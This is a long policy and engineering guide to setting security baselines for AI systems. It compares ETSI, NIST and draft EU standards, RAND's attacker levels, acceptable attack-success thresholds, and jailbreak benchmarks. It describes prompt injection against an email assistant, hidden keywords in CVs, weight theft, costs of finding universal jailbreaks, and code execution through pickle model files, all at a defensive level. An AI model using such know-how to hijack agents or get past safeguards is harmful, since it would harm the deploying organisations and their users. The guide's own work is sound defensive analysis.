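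When outsiders can reach a model over the internet, ETSI requires the developer to apply controls against attacks through that connection, such as a limit on how often users may query the model. It suggests no figure, so limits of ten and ten thousand queries a minute would both satisfy the wording, although the second would hardly slow an attacker trying to copy the model.

Developers have to test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and operators have to test the system before they deploy it. But many of the details are only recommendations, so a supplier could ignore them and still truthfully claim to meet every requirement. The recommendations include that testers be independent, that developers check that the model's outputs don't let people reverse-engineer the model or its training data, and that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

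For methods of assessment, ETSI EN 304 223 refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI*. It lists that document without a version or date, among references that are useful but not required, so a supplier can claim conformity with EN 304 223 without having used TS 104 216. A buyer who wants both has to check which version of TS 104 216 ETSI currently offers, then name both documents in the contract with version numbers. ETSI also has a report with examples of how to implement the provisions, TR 104 128, and a specification on continuous auditing, TS 104 008.

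Despite these gaps, EN 304 223 is the strongest candidate for a common reference. ETSI first published its content as a technical specification in April 2025. National standards bodies were consulted and voted on it from September to December, and ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that helped to run the UK consultation, promotes it as a common baseline. A common baseline has an advantage for buyers over an in-house list, because suppliers can prepare one set of evidence for many customers.

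### NIST's overlays are still an outline

NIST published a concept paper on its AI overlays in August 2025 and an annotated outline for a workshop on 14 January 2026. The outline covers organisations that use or fine-tune predictive models. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.)

The drafting method has three steps. First, NIST's staff match the attacks on machine learning listed in the agency's taxonomy with controls in SP 800-53, its general catalogue. Second, they identify the controls an organisation should already have in place. Third, they adapt the selection to two uses. In one, a company uses sensor data to predict machine failures and orders repairs automatically. In the other, an employer uses a model to screen CVs and predict which candidates will succeed.

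The two examples involve different attackers. The sensor data belongs to the company, so an attacker needs a way into its systems or equipment. Anyone can send in a CV, so the hiring model takes input from strangers by design. The outline covers both uses with one set of controls, and it considers models on the organisation's own machines together with those hosted by an outside provider.

The outline also assumes that every system has a moderate impact rating and that the organisation has already adopted NIST's standard controls for that rating. NIST asked for comments on this assumption and intends to revisit it. The overlay contains only the additions for AI, so a small company without a security programme would have to put the standard controls in place itself. An organisation whose model could cause a catastrophe would start from controls that are too weak for that risk.

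NIST worked out 11 controls as samples. An overlay can reword a control, add an explanation, or recommend a value where SP 800-53 leaves a blank for the organisation to fill in. NIST added an explanation to all 11 and reworded none. It recommended a value only for RA-05, the control on vulnerability scanning. It says the organisation should scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". An auditor can check the first two, but the organisation still has to choose the interval for regular scans.

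Another sample, CM-02, requires a "baseline configuration". The term is misleading here, because it means an organisation's record of how its own system is set up, which staff can use to spot later changes. The outline extends this record to machine-learning libraries, the data pipeline, and the model's architecture and configuration files. With a good record, an auditor could establish exactly which model is running, but not whether its setup is safe, because the outline contains no required values to compare it with. CM-06, on configuration settings, is the obvious place for those values, but it is among 48 further controls that NIST has listed by title only.

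The outline comes closest to setting an acceptance threshold in SA-15(01), on quality metrics. In SP 800-53, this control requires the developer to define quality metrics and show evidence of meeting them. The outline adds that the metrics can include resilience against known types of attack, and that models "are not expected to be deployed unless they meet" the metrics the organisation has defined. It assumes the same metrics apply whether the organisation trains the model or buys it from a vendor.

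An employer that uses a model to rank job applicants could apply this directly. If it worried that some applicants add invisible keywords to their CVs, it would decide how many such CVs in a hundred may reach the shortlist, test the model on them, and hold back any version that exceeds the limit. A competitor could follow the same outline with a limit ten times higher, but each would have a number that a customer or regulator could ask to see, which EN 304 223 does not guarantee. However, NIST put all this in the explanatory text and wrote only that the metrics "can" cover attacks, so an employer that measured only ordinary accuracy would not clearly have broken a rule.

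Some of the outline's advice would not work for a generative model. It recommends that organisations inspect incoming data for system commands, as they do to detect attacks on databases. That makes sense for a table of sensor readings, which should contain no commands, but an attacker's instruction to a language model may be an ordinary sentence in an email. The outline's further controls include differential privacy, which can make evasion easier. If the final overlay recommends it, the overlay should also tell organisations to test for that side effect.

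NIST plans separate volumes on generative models, agents, and controls for developers. It intended to publish drafts of the general volume, NISTIR 8605, and the predictive one, NISTIR 8605A, by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in June. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, still has the January outline and lists no draft of either volume. Under the January timetable, NIST would finish all the volumes in 2027, if resources allow.

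NIST renamed the COSAiS project COSIS in October 2026 because an executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST has not altered its earlier documents, so the January outline still has the old name, and searching under both names may help in finding a newer draft.

### The draft written for the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. High-risk is a legal category that includes systems for screening job applicants. The Act requires solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but a company can't test its product against that phrase. The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to make the requirement more definite.

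The draft sets out a fixed sequence of steps for the provider, its term for the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider describes the system's circumstances and assets, identifies its vulnerabilities and threats, and determines which risks matter. It then selects measures, tests them and documents the result. The draft sorts the measures by threat: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each threat, it gives measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. It covers threats to generative models in a single clause of about a page, which is short for a subject that includes chatbots and agents. Ordinary server security is outside the draft's scope.

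In the scope, CEN-CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a given solution "adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal", which is a stronger claim than any in EN 304 223. If the standard provides such criteria, two assessors who examine the same system should reach the same verdict, as they would when checking a server setting.

That depends mostly on two clauses. Clause 9.3 covers risk acceptance and links it to the controls for the AI system as a whole. Clause 11.9 sets out acceptance criteria for testing, but it shares a page with four other headings, so it has little room for separate limits for each kind of attack and system. Clause 11.9 could still be objective in a weaker sense if, for example, it required providers to set their limits before testing. That would prevent a provider from choosing a limit to match a disappointing result, but it would not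 make different providers' products comparable.

According to the draft's introduction, a provider can also use another measure where a technique is not reasonably attainable, if it can justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft aims for "appropriate" resilience and does not guarantee protection against all attacks. These provisions are sensible while the field's methods are still changing, but an assessor will often have to judge a written justification, and two assessors may judge it differently. For a company considering the draft as its baseline, clause 11.9 is the best place to start. Germany's standards institute sells its edition from €149.80.

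The testing part of the draft may prove more useful than its criteria. Its roughly four pages have headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers. One subclause covers what the attacker knows, which can change a result completely because an attacker who can read the weights has a much easier task than one who can only send queries. Another covers when in a system's life to test. An author could outline a test plan from these headings even if every number has to come from elsewhere.

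Some familiar terms also have different meanings in the draft. A "control" there is only a measure that limits or manages the consequences of an attack, whereas in NIST's catalogue it is any safeguard. Data poisoning includes tampering with documents that a model looks up while it answers. A web page with hidden instructions could therefore count as data poisoning or as indirect prompt injection, and a supplier that tested only one of these could describe its tests using either term. "Model theft" includes copying the weights file directly as well as imitating the model through queries. A contract that uses these terms should state which meaning applies.

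The word "robustness" can also mislead. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, notes that machine-learning researchers use it for unwanted changes in a model's output whether or not an attacker caused them. The draft's definition of cybersecurity covers only malicious third parties. A supplier may offer a high robustness score for a system that works well on blurred or badly lit photographs, but that score would be weak evidence of how the system handles deliberately altered ones.

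#### Timetable and legal effect

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, and then a formal vote on the revised text. The enquiry on prEN 18282 began on 7 May 2026. ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, gives 6 July as the closing date. German readers had until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

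Portail Qualité's *fiche technique ai act standards*, a fact sheet from Luxembourg, lists the draft European standard prEN 18282 as still under development, although it lists another AI standard from 2026 as published. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a page from a standards shop, gives the standard's publication date as 12 January 2027, which can only be a plan. A warning on the draft's cover prohibits referring to it as a European standard, so suppliers should not claim to meet EN 18282 until it is published.

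The final text may differ little from the draft. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that the technical board of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures in October 2025 to speed up its main AI standards. One measure allows publication after a positive enquiry, without a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the committee will then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a national body that asked for firmer acceptance criteria in the summer of 2026 will have to wait for a second edition.

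The standard would need more than publication to gain legal weight under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a published standard against the Act, and if the standard reflects the law accurately, a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then have a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume they meet the corresponding part of the law.

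Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's December bulletin, reports that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI standard to complete this procedure. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which deals with a company's processes. A provider with an excellent quality system can still have a model that is easy to attack, so a certificate for EN 18286 is not evidence of cybersecurity under Article 15. Conformity with EN 304 223 is not evidence either, at least in this legal sense, although that standard is European and uses some of the Act's vocabulary.

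The EU has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (Report, 2026), an article from an Azerbaijani news site, quotes the legal consultant Andres Ojaver, who blamed the delay on supporting infrastructure that was not ready and slow work on harmonised standards. If prEN 18282 appears in early 2027, companies will have less than a year to apply it before the first deadline, and the Commission will still have to complete its review.

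The draft cybersecurity standard deliberately does not create a separate system for managing risk. It relies on the provider's overall risk management process, which is the subject of a companion standard, prEN 18228. The companion may matter as much as the cybersecurity text, since anyone looking for the European answer to how much risk is acceptable will need to read both. It was open for comment in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

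### Documents with a narrower purpose

The Center for Internet Security's three AI guides extend its Controls, and unlike its well-known Benchmarks, they do not set required values. A team that already uses the Controls will know the structure and can assign the work quickly, but the guides do not specify what result to expect when the team attacks its own model.

ISO/IEC 27090, an international document on security threats to AI systems, was a draft international standard when CEN and CENELEC prepared prEN 18282. The European draft takes its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from ISO/IEC 27090, with small changes. An author writing for customers in several countries may prefer the ISO/IEC vocabulary, but would need to check whether the final version has appeared and whether it changed these definitions.

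General-purpose models, such as the large language models that many products share, fall under other articles of the AI Act. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable ones, those with "systemic risk", to carry out adversarial testing and to protect both the model and the equipment it runs on. A voluntary EU code of practice describes how developers can do this, and its security section deals largely with preventing theft of the weights. Such theft is a serious problem because a thief can remove the model's safeguards. But a company that rents the model will learn little from the code about how often the model would follow an instruction hidden in an email.

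### Choosing a starting document

A European bank that buys a fraud detector could begin with EN 304 223. The standard is finished, anyone can download it, and it divides the work between supplier and buyer. It recommends independent testing and repeat tests after major updates but does not require them, so the bank should ask the supplier which recommendations it follows as well as which requirements it meets.

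US federal agencies already work with SP 800-53, so they can try NIST's outline with little extra effort. They should treat the text as provisional and focus mainly on the quality metrics. An agency that wants to deploy a chatbot will have to wait for the volume on generative models or write its own additions.

For a company that sells hiring software in the EU, prEN 18282 is the document to prepare for. The company can organise its records around the draft's clauses now and adjust them when the final text appears. If it needs to show customers something before then, it can use EN 304 223, but not as proof of compliance with the AI Act.

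Whichever document an author starts from, the most important requirements will need the same parts as a server rule. For example, the bank could add a limit for its fraud detector to ETSI's provision on withstanding attacks. An attacker who can alter the amount and timing of a payment, and send the detector 1,000 trial payments, may get no more than a stated share of fraudulent payments past it. The bank would also specify how testers choose the payments, who carries out the test, and who may approve a detector that fails. Its suppliers could then measure their products against the same requirement.

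Most of that sentence describes how the bank's payment system works, and the bank's staff can fill in that part. Cloud providers' configuration baselines can supply values for the service that runs the model, but not the share of attacks that can be allowed to succeed. The bank has to know what a missed payment costs and how hard a thief would try in order to set that number.

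## Deciding the scope, the attacker and the acceptable risk

Anyone setting a limit on how many attacks may succeed must first decide which system the limit covers, what kind of attacker it assumes, and how much harm is tolerable. These decisions can differ greatly between products.

An employer uses a classifier to score résumés and passes the best-scoring applicants to a recruiter. NIST uses this example in its outline on predictive models, where the employer keeps updating the model with the results of interviews and hires. Another company has a large-language-model assistant that reads incoming email and attachments and can send messages for its staff. Although the classifier is a predictive model and the assistant is an agent, both take input from strangers.

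### What the baseline covers

A limit on attacks means little if the supplier and the customer have different components in mind, so the author should list them. Most products have training data, weights, serving software (the program that loads the weights and answers requests), and prompts. Many generative ones also have documents that the model looks up and tools that it can use. Who controls each component depends on how the organisation got the model:

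| Component | Released model on the organisation's own machines | Model the organisation has fine-tuned | Model rented through an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Developer for the original data, organisation for the added examples | Provider |
| Weights | Organisation, which holds a copy | Whoever hosts the fine-tuned model | Provider, which may replace them |
| Serving software | Organisation | Whoever hosts the model | Provider, though the organisation guards its own access keys |
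| Prompts | Organisation and its users | Organisation and its users | Organisation and its users, though the provider may add instructions |
| Retrieved documents | Organisation chooses the sources, outsiders may write the text | Same | Same |
| Tools | Organisation | Organisation | Organisation, except for tools built into the service |

Each requirement should go to someone who can meet it. If the email company rents its model, it has to ask the provider for evidence about poisoned training data. But it can decide by itself that the assistant may send mail only to colleagues. Nobody at the company controls what strangers write, so it would be pointless to require that incoming email contain no hostile instructions.

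Interview results become training data for the résumé classifier, so a recruiter who falsified them could gradually train the model to favour certain applicants. An author who listed only the original training data would miss this weakness.

People with special access belong on the list too. *Baseline Security Controls*, from the US research organisation RAND, sorts what needs protection into algorithms, compute, data and "human talent". It has separate lists of controls for cloud computing and for machines on the premises, because an organisation with its own machines also has to guard the building. One control gives a figure of 90 days for keeping records of who entered the computer rooms, but there is no comparable figure for attacks on the model's behaviour.

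### Describing the attacker

The author next has to specify the attacker's access, knowledge, number of queries and resources.

Access means what the attacker can read or change. A job applicant can change one résumé and learns only whether they get an interview. Someone who emails the assistant may never see a reply unless the attack makes the assistant send one. An insider may be able to edit the system prompt or copy the weights.

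Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the model, its training data and its defences. NIST's outline quotes the agency's own taxonomy on attacks that extract training data: "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". An author who assumes an ignorant attacker should therefore have a reason to think the details will stay secret. Job-seekers can share tricks online, and anyone with a credit card can rent a language model.

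Renting also makes it harder to specify how many queries an attacker gets. The email company can block a sender after ten suspicious messages, but an attacker can rent the same model, write a similar system prompt, and test messages thousands of times without contacting the company. The baseline should state one limit for queries to the real system and another for tests on a copy. Résumé screening has a similar problem, because one applicant gets few attempts but a business that coaches applicants could collect results from thousands of them.

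The attacker's resources are the hardest to specify from scratch, and here an author can borrow from work on protecting model weights.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) considers the same attackers but a different asset, the techniques that make models better.

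| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget | A measure added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and never on local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
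| SL4 | State-backed group on a standard operation | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | Weights in storage stay on a completely isolated network |

The people and budgets for SL3 describe an outside group. An insider has far less money but already has access to sensitive resources.

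RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and sending in soldiers. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then placed the defence against each method in the lowest security level (SL) whose attacker scored above 1. For example, if a method is feasible for a crime syndicate but not for a lone professional, the defence against it first appears at SL3. Each level also includes all the defences from the levels below it.

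The scheme lets a developer tell a customer which attackers it expects to keep out, which a bare list of controls does not. It doesn't give a probability of keeping them out. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the attacker or most of the attacker's operations, while the weaker definition of SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND calls its lists of measures informational and says they are not a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

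The 2024 levels also cover only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. They include extraction by querying, although most of the experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. RAND left out tampering with a model, interruptions to service, misuse of a legitimate interface, and poisoned training data. It counted prompt injection only when the attack makes a computer run code. A provider could therefore reach SL4 and still sell access to a model that forwards a customer's emails to a stranger. The levels also don't help an employer that screens résumés with a freely downloadable model, because anyone can already get the weights.

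Later work fills some of these gaps at the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft for companies that develop the most capable models. It is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 that adds protection against tampering and interruption. Data from outside must stay in isolation until software has screened it and a person has reviewed it. The team concedes that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers and calls reliable detection an open research problem. The email company could hardly copy the human review. If its assistant received 10,000 documents a day and each took one minute to review, the company would need about 21 people reviewing for eight hours a day.

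An author can still use RAND's attacker classes without adopting the rest. For the résumé classifier, the business that coaches applicants resembles the SL2 attacker, one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000. Criminals who already make money from fake invoices have good reason to attack the email assistant, so SL3's ten professionals are a better match there. One organisation can also use different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its research techniques at level 2.

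### Giving each system an impact tier

The attacker's strength is only part of the risk, because a strong attacker may have little to gain. Impact tiers group systems by the harm a successful attack would do. FIPS 199's ratings of low, moderate and high can serve as the tiers.

The résumé classifier belongs in the moderate tier. A leak would expose people's addresses and work histories, and qualified applicants would lose interviews if someone manipulated the scores. An outage matters less, since recruiters can read résumés themselves for a few days. NIST assumes the same rating in its outline.

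The email assistant belongs in the high tier because it reads confidential mail and writes messages that recipients will believe. An attacker who controlled it could send customers fraudulent bank details for their payments or leak the plans for a merger. If the assistant could not send mail or read the most sensitive mailboxes, a moderate rating might be fair. The tier should therefore be assigned to the whole product rather than to the model.

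### From tolerable harm to a threshold

Suppose the assistant reads 10,000 documents from outside each day, and one in 10,000 contains hostile instructions. (These figures are invented, but plausible.) That makes one attack a day, or 365 a year. If the company can tolerate one success a year, the attack success rate must be no higher than 1 in 365, or about 0.27 per cent. In general:

highest acceptable success rate = tolerable successes per year ÷ attacks per year

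The board can work out how many successful attacks to tolerate from the financial loss it accepts. If a successful attack costs €40,000 on average and the board accepts an expected loss of €40,000 a year, it can tolerate one success a year. If the average cost is €400,000, it can tolerate one every ten years, and the limit falls to 0.027 per cent.

One success a year is an average. If there are 365 independent attacks a year and each has a 1 in 365 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success during the year is 63 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 26 per cent. A company that wants to be 95 per cent sure of having no successful attacks in a year needs a success rate of about 0.014 per cent, nearly twenty times stricter. The author has to say whether the baseline means an average of one success a year or a 95 per cent chance of none.

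For a system in the high tier, even one successful attack a year may be too many, because a single attack could do severe damage, although most would probably do less. The company could set separate limits for minor and severe harm. For example, it might tolerate one unwanted message to a colleague each year, but only one leak of confidential files in fifty years. It could also make the worst outcomes harder to cause. If an employee has to approve every outgoing message and stops nine in ten harmful ones, the model could follow 2.7 per cent of hostile instructions and the company would still expect only one harmful message a year to get through. This assumes the employee is as alert in practice as in the test, even though an attacker will try to make the message look routine.

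The same arithmetic gives a much looser limit for the résumé classifier. Suppose the employer receives 20,000 applications a year and one in 50 contains a trick, such as invisible keywords. If it can tolerate 20 undeserved interviews from those 400 attempts, the limit is 5 per cent. That limit would cover only this kind of evasion, because poisoning and membership inference do different harm and need their own calculations.

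#### When nobody knows how many attacks there are

The weakest number in the calculation is the share of hostile documents. The limit changes in proportion to it:

| Hostile share of 10,000 documents a day | Attacks a year | Limit for one success a year | Limit for one success in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,650 | 0.027% | 0.0027% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 365 | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 37 | 2.7% | 0.27% |

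A company could justify almost any model by picking a convenient row. Its own records can't show which row is right, because they include only the attacks that someone noticed. RAND likewise notes that estimates of advanced hacking based on detected operations would systematically understate how often it happens.

Sampling helps a little. If staff read 3,000 randomly chosen documents and find nothing hostile, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are hostile. That still allows ten attacks a day, so a cautious company would have to use the first row. Finding none in 30,000 would justify using the second. Even then, the sample covers only past documents, and one well-publicised success could bring many imitators the next week.

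A baseline should therefore include the assumed attack frequency beside the limit, with the evidence for it and the frequency at which someone must recalculate the limit. If monitoring finds five attacks in a day, a limit based on one a day no longer protects the company as intended.

### Why random failure rates are a poor model

Engineers in other fields have agreed on numerical limits on risk. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. For systems that work continuously, each of its four levels limits the average number of dangerous failures per hour. The strictest allows fewer than one in 100 million hours. A similar scale for machine-learning models would be convenient.

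Engineers can record how often worn-out valves have failed, and the next thousand will probably behave much like the last thousand. But attackers look for the inputs on which a model fails and repeat them. A language model might resist 99.9 per cent of hostile emails in a test, but an attacker who finds one wording from the remaining 0.1 per cent can send it every time.

Even without such a discovery, an attacker can raise the chance of success by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 in 365 chance and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, and RAND similarly warns that the chance of at least one success is higher over many attempts. Keeping an attacker's total chance below 1 per cent over 1,000 attempts would require a success rate of about 0.001 per cent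 per attempt.

Redundancy also gives less protection against an attacker. If two safety valves each fail once in a thousand demands, and fail independently, both fail together once in a million. The same calculation can be wrong for two filters that each miss one hostile email in a thousand. If both miss the same unusual wording, an attacker has to find it only once, and the second filter adds almost nothing. Engineers also worry about shared causes of failure in valves, but an attacker deliberately searches for them in filters.

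IEC 61508 uses calculated failure rates mainly for random hardware faults. For design faults, including software faults, it relies on requirements for how people develop and check the system. A weakness to prompt injection resembles a design fault more than a random hardware fault, since every copy of the model has it.

It is still worth agreeing a number in advance, as safety engineers do, but the number should be a specified attacker's chance of success. For the email assistant, the limit could be that ten professionals with three months and unlimited practice on a copy have at most a 5 per cent chance of making it leak a confidential file. The company then doesn't have to guess how many hostile emails will arrive, though it still has to judge which attackers would bother. The annual rate remains useful for mass attacks, in which the senders don't adapt to one target.

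### Grades and limits that already exist

Some organisations have published numerical thresholds for models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, which gives language models one of five grades based on how often their responses break its rules. "Excellent" requires fewer than 0.1 per cent of responses to break the rules. The other four grades depend on how the model compares with a reference system. "Very Good" means less than half as many violations as the reference, "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many, "Fair" means between one and a half and three times as many, and "Poor" means more than three times as many.

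The reference is a composite of the two best-scoring models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons uses the worse score of the two, so at least two accessible models always earn "Good" or better. MLCommons had little other evidence on which to base the reference. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an earlier version, states that it was "not clear how to set the thresholds" because there was so little evidence about the safety of generative AI.

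The consortium has carried these grades over to security. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* tested 39 systems with hazardous requests, first plainly and then with jailbreaks. Jailbreaks lowered the grade of 35 systems, six of them by two steps, and none scored above "Good" under attack. The marks on the result charts appear to be the grade boundaries. If so, a model that breaks the rules on 7.7 to 23.1 per cent of requests is "Good", because grades are set relative to the reference, which breaks them on about 15 per cent. A "Good" grade is therefore no sign that the email company's limit of 0.27 per cent is within reach, although the limit and the grade concern different attacks.

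MLCommons also reports a "Resilience Gap", which is how far a model's share of acceptable responses falls when jailbreaks are used. The gap isolates the effect of the jailbreaks, but a limit on the gap alone would be a poor baseline, because a model that gives unacceptable responses to 40 per cent of requests both with and without jailbreaks has a gap of zero.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the cost of an attack instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks and wrote software that recombined them. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. They also estimated what an attacker with the same software would spend to find one. The estimate for Grok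 4.5 was $58 across every field they tested and $24 for hacking alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000.

When the threat is an adversary, a price is a better measure than a failure rate because it doesn't depend on how many attacks arrive, and an author can compare it directly with RAND's attacker budgets. An estimated price of $14,000 is just above the SL2 attacker's $10,000 budget and far below a crime syndicate's $1 million. However, FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and for some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by ten. The researchers also tested whether users could get dangerous help from a model, so the prices don't show how hard it would be to hijack an email assistant.

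Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that a model should withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers' models already defend against. The network company Cisco (2026) proposes that a person review any model whose results differ by more than 15 percentage points between testing regimes. This rule would not flag a model that is consistently weak.

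MLCommons and FAR.AI both based their bars largely on what existing models can do. Such bars are achievable, so there is no good excuse for a model that falls short. But they also move with the industry, regardless of the harm involved. If every available model followed 3 per cent of hostile instructions, that rate would count as normal. The email company's calculation would still give a limit of 0.27 per cent, and the company would have to restrict the assistant or do without it.

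### Who should set the figure

Most existing documents, including those from NIST and ETSI, leave the figure for acceptable risk to the organisation that deploys the model. Even at SL5, Thiergart and colleagues let each company decide which of its models are capable enough to need the protection.

There is a good case for this, since only the email company knows which mailboxes the assistant reads and how much harm a leak would do. RAND notes that general security frameworks have moved towards letting organisations define their own requirements, which makes the frameworks easier to fit to each organisation's needs. It adds that without a common way to calibrate, organisations can reach very different ideas of what robust security takes. RAND considers that reasonable where an organisation mainly risks its own money, but a problem where its security affects society.

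When a trick gets an unqualified applicant past the résumé classifier and onto the shortlist, the employer loses an hour on a pointless interview. The qualified applicant who was displaced may lose a job and will probably never find out why. An employer that counts only its own losses will choose a looser limit than applicants would.

A regulator can take those people into account. It could also require companies to report attacks, which would give it better evidence of how often they happen than any one company has. But a hospital, a bank and a law firm might all use the same email assistant, and their three regulators could set incompatible limits for its maker. Regulators may also be slow to change a limit after attackers find a new method.

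Standards bodies are better placed to make results comparable, because they can define an attempt, a success and each class of attacker so that 0.27 per cent means the same thing in every supplier's report. They know less about how much harm a given failure would do, and the suppliers who help to write a standard have an interest in limits that their products already meet. FAR.AI suggests that governments use a shared minimum when they buy AI systems. That could put pressure on suppliers without a new law, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* itself stresses that meeting the minimum does not certify a model as secure.

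The decision can be shared. A standards body could fix the measurements and the attacker classes. Where outsiders bear the harm, a regulator could set the most harm a company may tolerate, for instance one wrongly displaced applicant in a thousand. The company would then calculate the limit using its own traffic and costs, and could tighten it. An insurer that covered the losses would have reason to check the calculation.

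Until regulators and standards bodies specify the scope, the attacker and the acceptable risk, anyone writing an in-house baseline has to specify all three. A reviewer can't check a limit of 0.27 per cent on its own, so the entry for the email assistant should also give the 10,000 documents a day, the assumed share that are hostile, the loss from a successful attack, and the name of the manager who accepted it. A reviewer who thinks that attacks are ten times as common can then change one number and see that the limit should be 0.027 per cent.

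## Settings that can be fixed and checked like a server's

The attack limit for the email assistant depends on estimates of how often attacks arrive and what they cost, but many other requirements for the same product don't. The model is stored in a file, a program loads that file and answers requests over a network, and a gateway passes the assistant's commands to the mail system. All of these have settings, and a baseline author can require specific values for them today.

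NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other US agencies and those of four allied countries, recommends many of the measures but mostly leaves the values open. Rules of the following kind would cover most deployments:

| Group | Required value | Check | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| File format | Weights in safetensors or another format that cannot hold code | Inspect the contents of every file the server can load | Loading a model runs an attacker's program |
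| Hash and signature | Approved hash, approved signer | Recompute the hash and verify the signature before loading | Someone swaps the file |
| Versions | One exact version of the model, each library and the container | Search the configuration for `latest` and version ranges | The system changes without anyone deciding to change it |
| Network exposure | The server accepts connections only from its gateway | Read the listening address | Strangers reach the server directly |
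| Authentication | Every request carries a valid credential | Send a request without one; it must fail | Strangers use the model through the gateway |
| Query limit | A stated number per customer and period | Exceed it by one; the last request must fail | Attackers copy the model or practise on it at leisure |
| Output | Only the fields the product needs | Compare a response with the approved list of fields | Detailed scores help attackers recover training data |
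| Logging | User, time, model version and any tool call | Send a marked request and find it in the log | Nobody can reconstruct an attack |
| Identities | Separate accounts for training, deployment and serving | Try to write a test file beside the weights from the serving account; it must fail | A break-in at the server spreads to the weights |
| Tools | A list of permitted tools and limits on each | Compare the list in force with the approved one | A hijacked agent uses a tool nobody meant to give it |
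| Outbound network | Named destinations only | Try to connect elsewhere; it must fail | Malicious code sends data out |

### Files that run code when loaded

Python programmers often save a model with pickle, the language's built-in way to store an object in a file. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object, and some of them make Python import a function and call it. Machine-learning libraries use this to recreate their own data structures. An attacker can instead name a function that runs system commands. The commands run as soon as someone loads the file, even if nobody uses the model.

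A safetensors file has no such instructions. It begins with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. However, the model also needs code that defines how to combine the weights. If the server downloads that code from the same stranger who supplied the weights, the safer format achieves little. The Transformers library from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, has a setting for this called `trust_remote_code`, which a baseline should require to be `False`.

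Many older predictive models don't use safetensors at all. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, compared the formats that five popular libraries recommend. Their findings translate fairly directly into values for a baseline:

| Library | Refuse | Accept | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | `weights_only=False` | `weights_only=True` | The model's code comes from a trusted source |
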